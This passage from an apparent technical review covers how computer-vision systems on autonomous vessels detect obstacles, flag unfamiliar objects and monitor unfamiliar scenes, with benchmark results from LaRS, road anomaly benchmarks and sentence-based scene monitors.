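| LaRS | 67.6% | 80.4% | 73.4% | 97.2% |

The version trained on MaSTr1325 found 70% of the obstacles, compared with 80% for the version trained on LaRS. Its precision fell much more than this, to about five false detections for every two obstacles it found. WaSR behaved similarly when Bovcon and Kristan moved it from Koper to Singapore. LaRS also contains 1,323 frames from MaSTr1325. If any of these are in the test set, the network had already trained on them, and its performance would fall further in entirely new waters.

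The 153 difficult scenes that MaSTr1478 adds to MaSTr1325 nearly doubled precision but lowered recall by 3 points. This suggests that an operator who moves a vessel to a new area could remove many false detections by labelling even a small number of difficult local images.

### Night, reflections, rain and fog

In their 2023 comparison, Žust and colleagues found that moderate reflections did little harm, but strong reflections and night substantially lowered F1. River scenes were harder than lakes and the open sea, probably because they have more reflections and more varied backgrounds. Among the other conditions, the networks did best in sun glitter, fog and wakes, and worst in rain, with a dirty lens, or with plants and debris in the water.

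The good result for fog calls for some caution because annotators could label only what they could see, and they marked regions they could not reliably outline as "ignore". An obstacle completely hidden by fog therefore cannot count as a miss, although a ship could still hit it. The F1 score also excludes the shore, which the networks missed in the foggy MODS sequences.

Using earlier frames helped little on LaRS. WaSR-T had an F1 of 62.1%, compared with 61.6% for the single-frame WaSR, although it had produced far fewer false detections than WaSR in its developers' own tests. Žust and colleagues suspect that the earlier frames added less because the training set was larger and more varied. WaSR-T still outperformed WaSR at night.

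The three best entries of 2025 improved on the previous year's winners most in some of the hardest conditions, including heavy reflections, fog, and scenes with plants and debris. WSFormer, which came second, did best at night and in heavy reflections, glitter, rain and fog. Its developers had first trained it on WaterScenes, a separate maritime dataset.

These findings are based on few images. Only 157 of the 4,006 key frames show dawn, dusk or night, and night, rain and fog each account for less than 5% of the frames. If the test set has the same proportions, it contains fewer than 60 images each of night, rain and fog. A difference of a few points between two networks on rain images could easily be due to chance.

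A separate track in 2026 tested night more directly. The teams trained their networks on daytime images from the MULTIAQUA dataset, and the organisers tested them on images taken at night. The networks also had data from a thermal camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Despite this extra data, the change in light alone, an example of condition shift, made most of the networks nearly useless for finding moving obstacles. Overlap on moving obstacles fell from 78.8% by day to 35.4% at night for the winning network, and from 70.3% to 7.4% for the one in second place. The winning team had darkened its daytime images and added noise to imitate night, which nearly doubled its network's mean overlap on the night images.

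### PanSR and the current state of object recognition

The 2026 competition also had a track for panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel and also separates and names the individual objects. For LaRS this means three background classes (water, sky and static obstacles) and eight kinds of object. The measure is panoptic quality:

PQ = (average overlap of the matched objects) × TP / (TP + ½FP + ½FN)

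A predicted region matches a labelled one if they have the same class and overlap by more than half. The right-hand factor, recognition quality, is equivalent to the F1 score. The final score is the average over all 11 classes.

The leading method, *PanSR* (Žust and Kristan, 2024), is designed to detect small objects that related networks miss. Those networks start from a limited number of proposals, each of which can become one object, and take them from the highest-scoring pixels. A large ship has far more pixels than a buoy, so it can use up many of the proposals. PanSR instead predicts each object's centre and keeps one proposal per centre. It does this separately at five scales, so small objects compete mainly with other small objects. It also confines each object's mask to a slightly enlarged box, which stops the network from merging two boats that are far apart.

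On the 1,203 test images, PanSR has a panoptic quality of 57.3%. It scores 95.4% on the background classes but 43.0% on individual objects. The organisers entered it outside the competition. The best of the six teams in 2026 scored 53.5%, slightly less than the 2025 winner's 53.9%.

PanSR's lead is largest for the smallest objects, which are also the most numerous in the test set and the ones that every method misses most often. The two best entries beat it at night and in heavy reflections, and the winner also beat it in rain and fog. Both entries used a network first trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. Kiefer and colleagues suggest combining that kind of training with PanSR's approach to small objects. This seems sensible, since detecting a container in rain at 300 metres would require both.

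The score of 43.0% understates PanSR's ability to avoid obstacles because it counts a boat labelled "row boat" as an error. When the scoring ignores class, PanSR's quality on objects rises to 60.4% and its recognition quality rises from 55.0% to 75.8%. Part of this gain comes from a change in weighting. The ordinary score weights all eight classes equally, including very rare ones, while the class-free score pools all objects, and 69% of the objects in LaRS are boats or ships.

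Even when it ignores object class, panoptic quality is a poor measure of whether a boat can steer safely. Žust and colleagues note that merging two neighbouring boats into one object lowers the score a lot but hardly matters for avoidance. A few patches of water mislabelled as obstacles barely change the score, but they could make a small craft stop repeatedly.

### What happens to rare kinds of object

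In their 2023 comparison, Žust and colleagues recorded how the best panoptic network, a version of Mask2Former, labelled each kind of object. Labelling an object as water is the worst outcome, because the vessel then gets no warning of it.

| Kind of object | Cases | Correct name | Labelled as water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat or ship | 5,554 | 47.0% | 16.3% |
| Buoy | 864 | 35.3% | 31.4% |
| Other | 471 | 14.9% | 27.2% |
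| Row boat | 401 | 53.9% | 4.5% |
| Swimmer | 391 | 48.3% | 13.6% |
| Animal | 374 | 28.3% | 36.9% |
| Paddle board | 158 | 38.6% | 1.9% |
| Float | 20 | 5.0% | 0% |

The network gave only one of the 20 floating platforms the correct label, but it labelled most of them as static obstacles and none as water. This is how water segmentation should work for an unknown object. However, with only 20 cases, the result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

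Size is more likely than rarity alone to explain which objects the network missed, since Žust and colleagues describe the missed buoys, swimmers and animals as small. The network labelled almost a third of buoys as water, even though they are the second most common kind of object, and missed only 2% of paddle boards, which are much rarer.

The result is less encouraging for the "other" class, which comes closest to the container. The network labelled 128 of 471 such objects as water. It left another 78 "void", meaning it was not confident enough in any label for them. A system can treat void regions as obstacles, as Žust and colleagues did when they scored these networks for obstacle detection.

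One team in the 2026 embedded track reported that most of the obstacles its network missed on LaRS were small or rare and appeared in unusual light, according to its technical report, reproduced by Kiefer and colleagues. The team cut about 30,000 obstacles out of three other datasets and pasted them into its training images. The resulting network still found only 56.4% of the obstacles, but it also had to be small enough for the embedded device, so the result does not show whether the pasting helped.

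None of these results measures how well segmentation works on unfamiliar objects. All eight kinds of object in LaRS, including "float" and "other", appear in both the training and test images. Some test objects in the "other" class may be unlike anything in training, but they are not labelled as such. The segmentation networks tested on MODS were trained on MaSTr1325, which labels buoys, boats and piers all as "obstacle", so it is impossible to tell from the labels which kinds of object in the test were new.

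### How to build a test with a withheld class

LaRS is detailed enough to properly test how well a network detects unfamiliar objects. Researchers could train two networks that differ only in whether their training images include one kind of object, then compare how often each network detects it.

Animals would be a reasonable first choice. LaRS has 765 of them, and they look less like boats than row boats or paddle boards do. The organisers keep the labels of the official test set private, so an outside researcher would have to work with the 2,803 training and validation images. The steps would be:

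1. Divide the images that contain animals into two halves, A and B, and keep all frames from one video in the same half.
2. Train the first network on half A together with the images that contain no animals.
3. Train the second network without half A. To keep the amount of training equal, hold back some animal-free images from the first network and use them here to replace half A.
4. Test both networks on half B, and count an animal as found if the network labels it as any kind of obstacle.

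The researcher would have to remove the images that contain animals, not just the animal labels. Otherwise the animals would count as water, and the second network would learn to ignore them. The researcher would also have to search the "other" class and the static obstacles for mislabelled animals, and avoid pasting animals into the training images.

The difference in recall between the two networks shows how much recall drops when the objects are unfamiliar. The comparison should group the animals by size, because otherwise good results on a few large swans could hide many missed ducks. It should also report false detections for both networks, since a network can find more new objects by labelling more of the water as obstacle. If half B contained 200 animals and a network found 60% of them, treating each animal as an independent case would give a margin of error of about 7 percentage points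 either way. The true margin would be wider, because animals in the same flock are not independent.

Most of these networks start with weights learned from large collections of everyday photographs, which are likely to contain birds. So even if the maritime training included no animals, the network may have been trained on some earlier. Drifting containers probably appear in far fewer of those photographs, so the test could underestimate how often a network would miss one. Repeating the test with paddle boards, swimmers and the "other" class would at least show whether novelty reduces detection by a similar amount for objects that look very different. Testing containers would require footage of real ones adrift, at several distances and in several sea states.

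## How can a model mark the objects it does not recognise?

Water segmentation labels a floating container, a familiar boat and an unusual patch of ripples all as "obstacle". An anomaly score for each pixel or region can show how unfamiliar each of the three looks. Most scoring methods come from research on road driving, and *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) compares them on two tasks.

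In anomaly segmentation, a model has to find every region that fits none of its training classes, which here are the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. The test set has 100 images with 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the image. In obstacle segmentation, the model has to find anything that blocks the road, whether or not it belongs to a training class. The test set for this task has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps, and the scoring ignores everything off the road. The obstacles are much smaller than the anomalies, covering 0.1% of the image on average, compared with 4.1%.

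A ship needs obstacle segmentation for collision avoidance because it must avoid a kayak, which may be on its class list, as well as an unlisted container. It also needs anomaly segmentation to identify when an operator's help is needed. If the detector labels the container "buoy", a high anomaly score would indicate that the label is unreliable, so the planner could keep a wider distance and send the image to an operator.

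Anomaly segmentation would be a poor basis for steering, since it could ignore a kayak and flag an odd-looking crane on the quay. It could also produce too many requests for help. Sitaldin (2022), in a thesis on surveillance, notes that most unknown objects are harmless, so an alert for each one creates a lot of unnecessary work. Jiao and colleagues treat obstacle detection for USVs as anomaly detection, because they define anything that could force the craft off course as abnormal. That definition suits collision avoidance, but it does not distinguish solid objects from unfamiliar ones.

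### Scores from the class outputs

The simplest methods use numbers that a segmentation network already computes at each pixel: the raw class scores z_k, also called logits, or the softmax probabilities p(k). Three common anomaly scores are:

- low maximum probability: 1 − max_k p(k)
- maximum logit: −max_k z_k
- energy: −ln Σ_k exp(z_k)

All three are higher when the pixel fits the known classes less well. The table shows their values for three invented pixels and a network with four classes.

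| Pixel | Logits (water, sky, ship, buoy) | Probability score | Logit score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 5.0, 2.0, 4.5, 7.0 | 0.18 | −7.0 | −7.2 |
| Container | 1.0, −2.0, 0.5, 3.0 | 0.18 | −3.0 | −3.2 |
| Edge of a ship, against water | 6.0, 0.0, 6.0, 1.0 | 0.50 | −6.0 | −6.7 |

For the container pixel, the highest logit is 3.0, for "buoy". The four exponentials add up to 24.6, and exp(3.0) is 20.1, so the probability of "buoy" is 82% and the probability score is 0.18. The real buoy gets the same score because each of its logits is 4 higher, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. The logit score separates the two pixels, at −3.0 for the container and −7.0 for the buoy. The probability score is highest at the edge of the ship, where the logits for ship and water are both high and close together. A monitor that used the probability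 score would tend to raise false alarms along the outlines of familiar objects.

The logit and energy scores work only if unfamiliar objects produce low logits, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Their advantage over the probability score can also be small. *OSR-ViT* (2024) compares the probability and logit scores on everyday photographs using AUROC, the share of random pairs of one known and one unknown object in which the unknown object gets the higher anomaly score. The AUROC was 84.0% for the probability score and 86.5% for the logit score.

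### Regions that no class claims

Pixel scores are often speckled, because each pixel gets its own score. Mask-based networks such as Mask2Former, which Žust and colleagues tested on LaRS, reduce this problem by proposing whole regions. Each proposal n has a mask value m_n(i) between 0 and 1 for every pixel i, and a probability p_n(k) for every class k. One common anomaly score is

s(i) = 1 − max_k Σ_n p_n(k) · m_n(i)

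Suppose one proposal is 95% likely to be water, but its mask value at the container is only 0.1. A second proposal covers the container with a mask value of 0.9, but is only 20% likely to be a ship. The water score is then 0.095 and the ship score 0.18, so the anomaly score is 0.82. The whole container gets a similar anomaly score because the same proposals cover all of it.

On LaRS, a score like this could flag the "other" objects that Mask2Former left unlabelled. But the network labelled even more of the "other" objects as water, and such an object gets a low anomaly score if the water mask covers it with high confidence.

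### Redrawing the image

Resynthesis can catch an object even when the network confidently gives it the wrong label. The segmentation network first predicts a label map ŷ from the image x. A second network, G, then draws a new image from the labels alone, and a third, D, compares the two images:

s(i) = D(x, G(ŷ))_i

If the segmentation network labels the container as water, G generates water in its place. D then compares the generated image with the camera image and should report a mismatch there. D has to be a trained network because G may give even a correctly labelled car a different colour, so subtracting one image from the other would flag almost everything. Chan and colleagues consider this comparison step the main limitation of such methods.

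Road inpainting applies the same idea without a label map. The software erases a patch of road, fills it in from the surrounding surface and compares the result with the original. Plain asphalt looks nearly the same afterwards, while a tree stump disappears.

### Training with outliers

Another approach gives the network examples of things it should not recognise. Researchers may cut objects out of other photographs, paste them into the training scenes and train the network to be unsure about their pixels. One such loss is

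L = mean over known pixels of [−ln p_i(y_i)] + λ · mean over outlier pixels of [−(1/K) Σ_k ln p_i(k)]

Here y_i is the correct class of pixel i, K is the number of classes and λ sets how much the outliers count. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second term is smallest when all K classes are equally likely. If the container pixel in the table were a pasted outlier, it would contribute 2.58 to the second term. Training would push this towards 1.39, the value when each of the four classes has a probability of 25%. At sea, the monitor would use the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ_k p(k) ln p(k), as its anomaly score, since entropy is highest when the classes are equally likely.

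The method works only if real unknown objects resemble the outliers in ways the network can use. A pasted suitcase has a sharp outline, no waterline and no reflection, so a network could learn to recognise these signs of pasting, which half-submerged steel lacks, instead of unfamiliarity. *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP* (2020) produces outliers with a generative model, so nobody has to choose objects by hand, but these outliers may not resemble half-submerged steel either.

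### Results on the road

Chan and colleagues tested all of these families except the mask-based networks in 2021. They also tested a void classifier and embedding density. A void classifier learns an extra class from outlier data, much as a vessel detector learns "other". Embedding density flags features that were rare in training. The table is based on their counts. An object counts as found if it overlaps the marked area by more than 25%, and a marked region counts as false if 25% or less of it is a real anomaly or obstacle.

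| Method | Anomalies found (of 262) | False regions per image | Obstacles found (of 388) | False regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low maximum probability | 22% | 6.8 | 34% | 4.6 |
| Void classifier | 31% | 8.0 | 10% | 1.1 |
| Embedding density | 59% | 14.4 | 63% | 33.6 |
| Image resynthesis | 64% | 11.9 | 26% | 2.3 |
| Road inpainting | not tested | not tested | 80% | 1.8 |
| Maximised entropy, trained with outliers | 68% | 4.1 | 65% | 0.5 |

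Training with outliers gave the best overall results on both tasks. However, the void classifier, which also used outlier data but had a single "none of the above" class, worked badly, especially for obstacles. This suggests that much depends on how a network uses outlier data. Road inpainting found the most obstacles but marked more than three times as many false regions as maximised entropy.

The results also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work on a ship. Chan and colleagues chose each method's threshold to give the best pixel-level F1 on the test labels, but on a ship the threshold has to be set before the voyage. They also discarded any marked region smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly task and 50 pixels in the obstacle task. The container at 300 metres covers about 200 pixels in an image from the Finnish sightseeing boat, so the anomaly rule would discard it even if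 the network marked it perfectly.

Newer mask-based networks do better than maximised entropy. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) builds on one of them, Mask2Anomaly, by adding features that a model has learned from images and text together. The benchmark's three region-level measures are average overlap with the real objects, average precision of the marked regions, and F1. On these measures, the 2026 method scores between 49% and 60% for anomalies and between 61% and 73% for obstacles, compared with 35% to 49% and 48% to 63% for maximised entropy.

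Results can still vary widely between road datasets. On Lost and Found, a set of German street scenes with objects left on the road, Mask2Anomaly had an average precision over all thresholds (AuPRC) of only 46.0%. The 2026 method raised it to 69.5%.

Some recent comparisons rest on very few images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports results on the benchmark's validation sets. Chan and colleagues provided only 10 anomaly images and 30 obstacle images for these sets. The 2026 method's AuPRC is 4.7 points higher for obstacles and 1.3 points lower for anomalies than that of Maskomaly, an earlier mask-based method. One or two images could account for these differences.

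A low false-positive rate per pixel can also be misleading. When the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, maximised entropy wrongly marks 0.8% of the other road pixels. If a ship's camera image contained 500,000 pixels of water, the same rate would produce 4,000 false pixels, 20 times the area of the container.

### What changes on water

The most important assumption that fails at sea is that the surface is stable. Road inpainting can predict a missing patch of asphalt from the asphalt around it, but no method can predict the exact position of the next wave crest. Resynthesis has the same problem, because the label "water" does not specify where the foam and glitter are. The comparison network would have to learn to ignore any mismatch that could be a wave, and it might then also ignore a low, dark container that resembles a trough.

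Even roads vary enough to cause errors. Embedding density marked 33.6 false regions per image in the obstacle task, and Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of such methods to road surfaces that differ from those in Cityscapes. They also excluded 85 images of night and extreme weather from their experiments because these differed too much from the training data. Ships routinely meet new sea states and low sun. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists glare, wakes and rapid changes in appearance among the causes of failure in maritime datasets.

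Road methods can also rely on the layout of the scene. In the obstacle task, road surrounds every obstacle, and scoring covers only the road and the obstacles. From a low camera on a small craft, however, the top of the container appears against the sky. *LARAD* (2026) uses the spatial layout of a road scene to detect anomalies, but open water has no lanes, kerbs or pavements to show where an object does not belong.

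The road benchmark provides no direct evidence of how well the pixel and mask scores work on water, because Chan and colleagues marked water in the background of its anomaly images as "void", which excludes it from the scoring. The scores could still be useful at sea because they do not require a predictable surface, but someone would need to test them on waves, wakes and reflections that were absent from training.

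### Detectors with an "unknown" output

An open-set detector draws boxes around objects like a vessel detector, but it can also label a box "unknown object". It has to decide whether a region contains an object and whether that object belongs to a known class. OSR-ViT uses a separate network for each decision. The first proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object, and the second compares the contents of each box with the known classes and computes an anomaly score.

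*OSR-ViT* includes a test on overhead images of coastal regions, with about 2,000 labelled ships for training. The dataset divides ships into 50 classes, and the test treats the "other" ship categories as unknown. The larger version of the detector was better at detecting unknown ships than at distinguishing them from known ones. It rated an unknown ship as more object-like than a patch of background in 94% of random pairs. Using the energy score, it rated an unknown ship as less familiar than a known one in 77% of pairs. A container seen from a ship's bridge could be harder to detect, since all the unknown objects in this test were ships seen from above.

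Open-vocabulary detectors replace the fixed class list with text. One network turns each image region into a vector v, another turns a phrase into a vector u, and the detector reports the region if the two are similar enough:

similarity = v · u / (‖v‖ ‖u‖)

*MarineDet* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses such a shared space to detect kinds of underwater objects that were absent from training. On a ship, an operator could add "floating shipping container" to the prompt without retraining the detector, but someone still has to think of containers before the voyage. A vague prompt such as "floating object" avoids this problem only if the model has learned to connect those words with a dark steel corner in the waves. Open-vocabulary models may be more useful for suggesting a name to the operator after another method has marked the object.

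### Tests on vessels and buoys

In *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods* (2021), Ward, Borden and colleagues found little earlier work that applied out-of-distribution (OOD) methods to ships. They tested such methods on a vessel classifier, using synthetic overhead images, to see how it would respond to vessel classes that were rare or absent in training. This kind of classifier usually runs after a detector, so an OOD test at that stage cannot recover an object the detector missed. In *Ship classification from overhead imagery using synthetic data and domain adaptation* (2019), for example, a separate method first finds the ship and passes only the result to the classifier.

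The software company Kitware (2024) trained a detector and a novelty detector on eight classes of object, excluding buoys, in onshore colour footage from the Singapore Maritime Dataset. It then tested both on images that contained buoys. In an example from the same project, the detector labelled a buoy as a vessel, but the novelty detector gave it a high novelty score. Kitware also claims that fog, new viewpoints and new lighting do not disturb the novelty detector. This would matter a great deal on a ship, but it is the developer's own claim about a small demonstration.

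### MarUCOD: unknown objects of concern

*MarUCOD* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines detection, water segmentation and an OOD test in one system for coastal defence, where the objects of concern include mines and rafts. The system is meant to report unknown objects on the water while ignoring cars, buildings and other clutter on the shore.

The system first runs YOLOv7, a detector trained on 80 everyday classes, with the confidence threshold lowered from 0.25 to 0.05. It keeps every box and ignores the class labels. This recovers some of the weak responses that a normal threshold would remove, but it still misses objects that produce no response.

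A segmentation network then labels each pixel as water, sky or obstacle. The software groups touching obstacle pixels and treats a group as land if enough of the pixels around it are sky. It discards boxes that lie on land or in the sky.

The last step compares each remaining box with known ships. The software crops the box, resizes it to 128 pixels and uses a network trained on everyday photographs to turn it into a feature vector z. Beforehand, Yoon and colleagues had sorted the features of ships from the SeaShips dataset into 30 clusters with centres μ_k. The anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centre:

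s = min_k [1 − μ_k · z / (‖μ_k‖ ‖z‖)]

If z points in almost the same direction as one of the centres, s is close to 0 and the object counts as a known ship. The threshold is the score that 95% of the training ships stay below, so about 5% of them would count as unknown.

Yoon and colleagues tested the system on 13 videos from two public datasets, five from MID and eight from MODD. They counted anything on the water other than a ship as unknown. They compared the system with STUD, an open-set detector that learns about unknown objects from video, which they also trained on SeaShips.

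| System | Recall | Precision | F1 | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STUD | 48.7% | 20.0% | 25.6% | 14.3 |
| MarUCOD without the land and sky filter | 68.2% | 63.5% | 62.3% | 32.4 |
| MarUCOD with the filter | 65.0% | 76.8% | 67.7% | 15.5 |

The filter reduced the share of false reports from 36% to 23%, but it also lowered recall by 3 points and halved the speed. The rule for recognising land may have caused part of the drop in recall. MODD contains the videos from the 2015 catamaran, whose low camera can show an object against the sky, so the filter could classify the object as land and discard it. It could discard the container for the same reason.

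The results probably overstate how well the system would work elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues seem to have chosen the number of clusters, the crop size and the distance formula by their scores on the same 13 videos. Changing the crop size alone moved F1 without the filter from 46% at 64 pixels to 62% at 128 and 43% at 256. They also left out the videos with no unknown objects, so precision excludes any false reports from those videos, even though a ship will spend most of its time in waters with no unknown objects.

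Distance could cause further errors. At 300 metres, the software would have to stretch the container's 30 by 7 pixels to fill the 128-pixel crop, which would blur it. A distant fishing boat would be just as blurred, and both could end up far from the clusters if the training ships were larger and sharper. The system might then correctly report the container but wrongly report the fishing boat too, because the score measures any difference from the training crops, including a lack of detail.

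## How can a monitor tell that a whole scene is unfamiliar?

A vessel detector may be unreliable in unfamiliar scenes, such as a harbour unlike any in the training images, drifting ice or thick smoke, as well as around unknown objects. A scene monitor gives the whole image one anomaly score, so it can respond to such scenes even when the detector draws no boxes, but the score doesn't show where in the image the problem is.

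### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image x into a much shorter list of numbers, then rebuilds the image from that list as x̂. Engineers train it on normal images only, so that it learns to make the following error small:

E(x) = (1/N) · Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i and N is the number of pixels. The short list cannot hold every detail, so the network keeps what normal images have in common. It should rebuild a familiar harbour well and a burning quay badly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of runtime monitors by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), describes a case in simulated driving where such a monitor detected changes in the weather and so predicted the car's mistakes.

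At sea, averaging over the image hides small objects. Suppose an image has two million pixels and half of them show water. The autoencoder can't predict individual waves, so it is wrong by 0.05 on each water pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. These errors alone contribute 0.00125 to E. The floating container at 300 metres covers 30 by 7 pixels. If the autoencoder replaced it with water and was wrong by 0.2 on each of those pixels, E would rise by only 0.000004, or about 0.3%. A slightly rougher sea that raised the error on each water pixel from 0.05 to 0.051 would raise E twelve times as much.

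An autoencoder is also separate from the detector, so another team can build it without retraining the detector. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that two networks trained on the same images may learn different features. The autoencoder might therefore reconstruct a scene well even though the detector performs badly on it.

### Distance from the training scenes

A feature-distance monitor averages the detector's features over the whole image to get a single vector for the scene. Engineers compute and store this vector for every training image before the voyage. On board, the monitor measures how far the current image's vector is from the stored ones.

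One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

D(f) = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

μ is the average training vector. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The formula measures distance in units of normal variation. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 across the training images, another has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two vary independently. A change of 1 in the first feature is then only half a standard deviation, while the same change in the second is ten.

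The Mahalanobis distance treats all training scenes as a single group with one average, which can fail if the training images come from very different places. In an invented example, a single feature has values between −1 and 1 in harbour images and between 9 and 11 in open-sea images. If there are equally many of each, the average is about 5. A new scene with a value of 5 resembles neither group, but its Mahalanobis distance is close to zero.

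A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids this problem by measuring the distance to individual training scenes:

d_k(f) = ‖f − f_(k)‖

f_(k) is the k-th closest training vector, and k is usually a small number. In the example, the new scene is at least 4 away from every training image, so it gets a high score. The drawback is that the monitor has to store many vectors and search through them for each new image. It can save time by storing only the centres of clusters, as MarUCOD does for crops of individual ships.

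Engineers also have to choose which layer of the detector to take the features from. Early layers preserve raw detail, and later ones reflect how the network interprets the image. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for this choice, and the best layer and method differ from one dataset to another. Combining several layers makes the choice less critical but takes more computing time. Averaging the features from any layer dilutes the container's influence, much as averaging over pixels does.

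### Records of normal neuron activity

A monitor can also check the detector's neurons one at a time. A neuron is a unit of the network that outputs one number, its activation, for each image. In 2022, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues extended this method from image classifiers to object detectors in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*.

The version for classifiers stored a normal range for each neuron and each class. This suits a detector badly, because one image can show both a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian affects only a few neurons, and these change with the pedestrian's position. Hashemi and colleagues therefore ignored the classes and stored one range per neuron:

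[μ_i − k·σ_i, μ_i + k·σ_i]

μ_i and σ_i are the average and standard deviation of neuron i's activation over normal images, and k is about 2. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 5% of them fall outside the range even in normal images. A single neuron outside its range therefore means little, and the score is the share of neurons that are outside:

A(x) = neurons outside their range / all monitored neurons

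The monitor then compares this share with those from a separate calibration set of normal images:

p(x) = calibration images with a share of at least A(x) / all calibration images

Suppose 8% of the neurons are outside their range in a new image, and 3 of 100 calibration images reach 8%. Then p is 3%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Hashemi and colleagues tested the method on a detector trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. They used 500 images to set the ranges and 100 for calibration, and monitored the last two hidden layers separately. The table shows how many of 100 images the monitor flagged in each test.

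| Test images | Last hidden layer | Layer before it |
|---|---|---|
| New Cityscapes images | 3 | 6 |
| Random noise, variance 0.02 | 7 | 9 |
| Random noise, variance 0.04 | 91 | 92 |
| Random noise, variance 0.06 | 100 | 100 |
| Weakest deliberate attack on the detector | 65 | 61 |
| KITTI, another set of road images | 100 | 100 |
| A2D2, another set of road images | 100 | 100 |

The mildest noise made the detector miss many objects, though it still found large ones, and the monitor flagged fewer than one in ten of these images. But the monitor flagged every KITTI image, even though these were recorded from a car in a German city, like much of Cityscapes. It may have reacted to a different camera or image format. If so, a ship that replaced its bridge camera could get an alarm on every frame until someone recalibrated the monitor, whether or not the detector still worked.

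All of these images show roads, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for waves or glitter. At 300 metres, the container would probably be too small for this method because it covers about 0.01% of a two-million-pixel image. Even if it disturbed neurons over an area 50 times its own size, it would affect only 0.5% of the neurons, a change that could easily go unnoticed within the normal variation around 5%.

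### Comparing sentences

The monitor that Christensen and colleagues use to call a slower vision-language model works on descriptions of the scene. They adapted it from a method that Sinha and colleagues had published for robots in 2024. It works as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, writes one sentence about the camera image. Its instructions are to concentrate on objects and hazards that matter for navigation, and to leave out the vessel itself and the people on board.
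2. A second model turns the sentence into a vector e. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. The monitor compares e with the vectors e_i of 1,000 normal scenes, which it has stored in advance.
4. It raises an alarm if even the most similar stored scene is too different.

The anomaly score is

s(e) = 1 − max_i [(e_i · e) / (‖e_i‖ ‖e‖)]

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which MarUCOD also uses for crops of ships. The method is a nearest-neighbour monitor that uses the meaning of a sentence instead of the detector's features.

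Christensen and colleagues set the threshold by scoring each stored scene against the other 999. They chose 0.2375, the value that 95% of these scores did not exceed. The monitor therefore flags an image if its best match has a similarity below 0.7625.

Suppose the model describes a scene as "A shipping container floats ahead in open water near a wooded island", and the closest stored sentence has a similarity of 0.70. The score is 0.30, so the monitor raises an alarm. If the model leaves out the container and writes only "Open water near a wooded island", the closest stored sentence might have a similarity of 0.95. The score is then 0.05, and the monitor doesn't raise an alarm.

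This approach has an important advantage at sea because a one-sentence description seldom includes the exact positions of waves, foam and glitter, so they don't affect the score much. An operator can also read the description to see what the monitor reacted to, which isn't possible with a distance between feature vectors.

Christensen and colleagues took their normal images from ABOShips-PLUS, a revised version of the dataset from the Finnish sightseeing boat. They tested the monitor on another 100 images from that dataset and on 10 synthetic anomalies, including a burning dock, ice sheets and floating containers. It caught all 10 anomalies and raised false alarms on about 4% of the normal images. At one image per second, that would be around 140 false alarms an hour.

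The test is too small to establish a low miss rate. Catching 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 26%. The 4 false alarms in 100 images are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of roughly 2% to 10%. Because the threshold is set so that 5% of the stored scenes exceed it, a result near 5% mainly confirms that the test images resembled the stored ones. Normal images from another harbour, or from the same one in winter, could easily produce more false alarms.

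The monitor processes 0.5 to 1 image per second. At 10 knots, a vessel travels 5 to 10 metres between images, so that rate is fast enough for a container 300 metres ahead. However, the vision-language model ran in the cloud, so a vessel that lost its data connection would also lose the monitor.

### What a sentence leaves out

The monitor can react only to what the sentence describes. A single sentence about a busy harbour has to leave out most of what is there, and the model may miss a small object entirely. The instructions also exclude the vessel itself from the description, so a fire on its own deck might not appear.

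A separate experiment in the same paper suggests which hazards a sentence describing a scene is likely to omit. Christensen and colleagues showed several vision-language models 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. The models briefly described the hazard, what it implied and what the vessel should do. Another language model scored their answers against human-written descriptions.

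Christensen and colleagues then looked at the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers. It contained 64% of the answers about diver flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 12% of those about signs and 1% of those about fires. In most of the poor answers, the model had overlooked the hazard or misread it, typically as an ordinary buoy or clutter. If GPT-4o described the container as a buoy, the sentence would look normal and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

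The experiment did not test the monitor itself. It used different instructions, and GPT-4o was only one of the models. Newer models may also notice more than those available in 2025. Its results still give reason to doubt the monitor's perfect score on the ten anomalies. The flags and people in the experiment were real but small in the image, while the fires and signs had been added with an image editor. The monitor's ten anomalies were also all synthetic, and if they were as conspicuous as the fires, they were among the easier cases.

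The monitor has not yet been shown to work on the water either. In five trial runs with a 5-metre research ferry, Christensen and colleagues triggered the alert by hand to test the next step, in which a model chooses a cautious manoeuvre.

### Monitors that watch the vessel's own motion

Some monitors for autonomous vessels don't use a camera at all. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, look for unusual motion. A digital twin is a computer model that runs alongside the real vessel and receives its data. Theirs has two parts. One network uses the last 60 seconds of data, such as speed, rate of turn and rudder angle, to predict the vessel's motion over the next 60 seconds. An autoencoder then tries to reproduce each predicted state S as Y:

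RE = √[Σ_j (S_j − Y_j)²]

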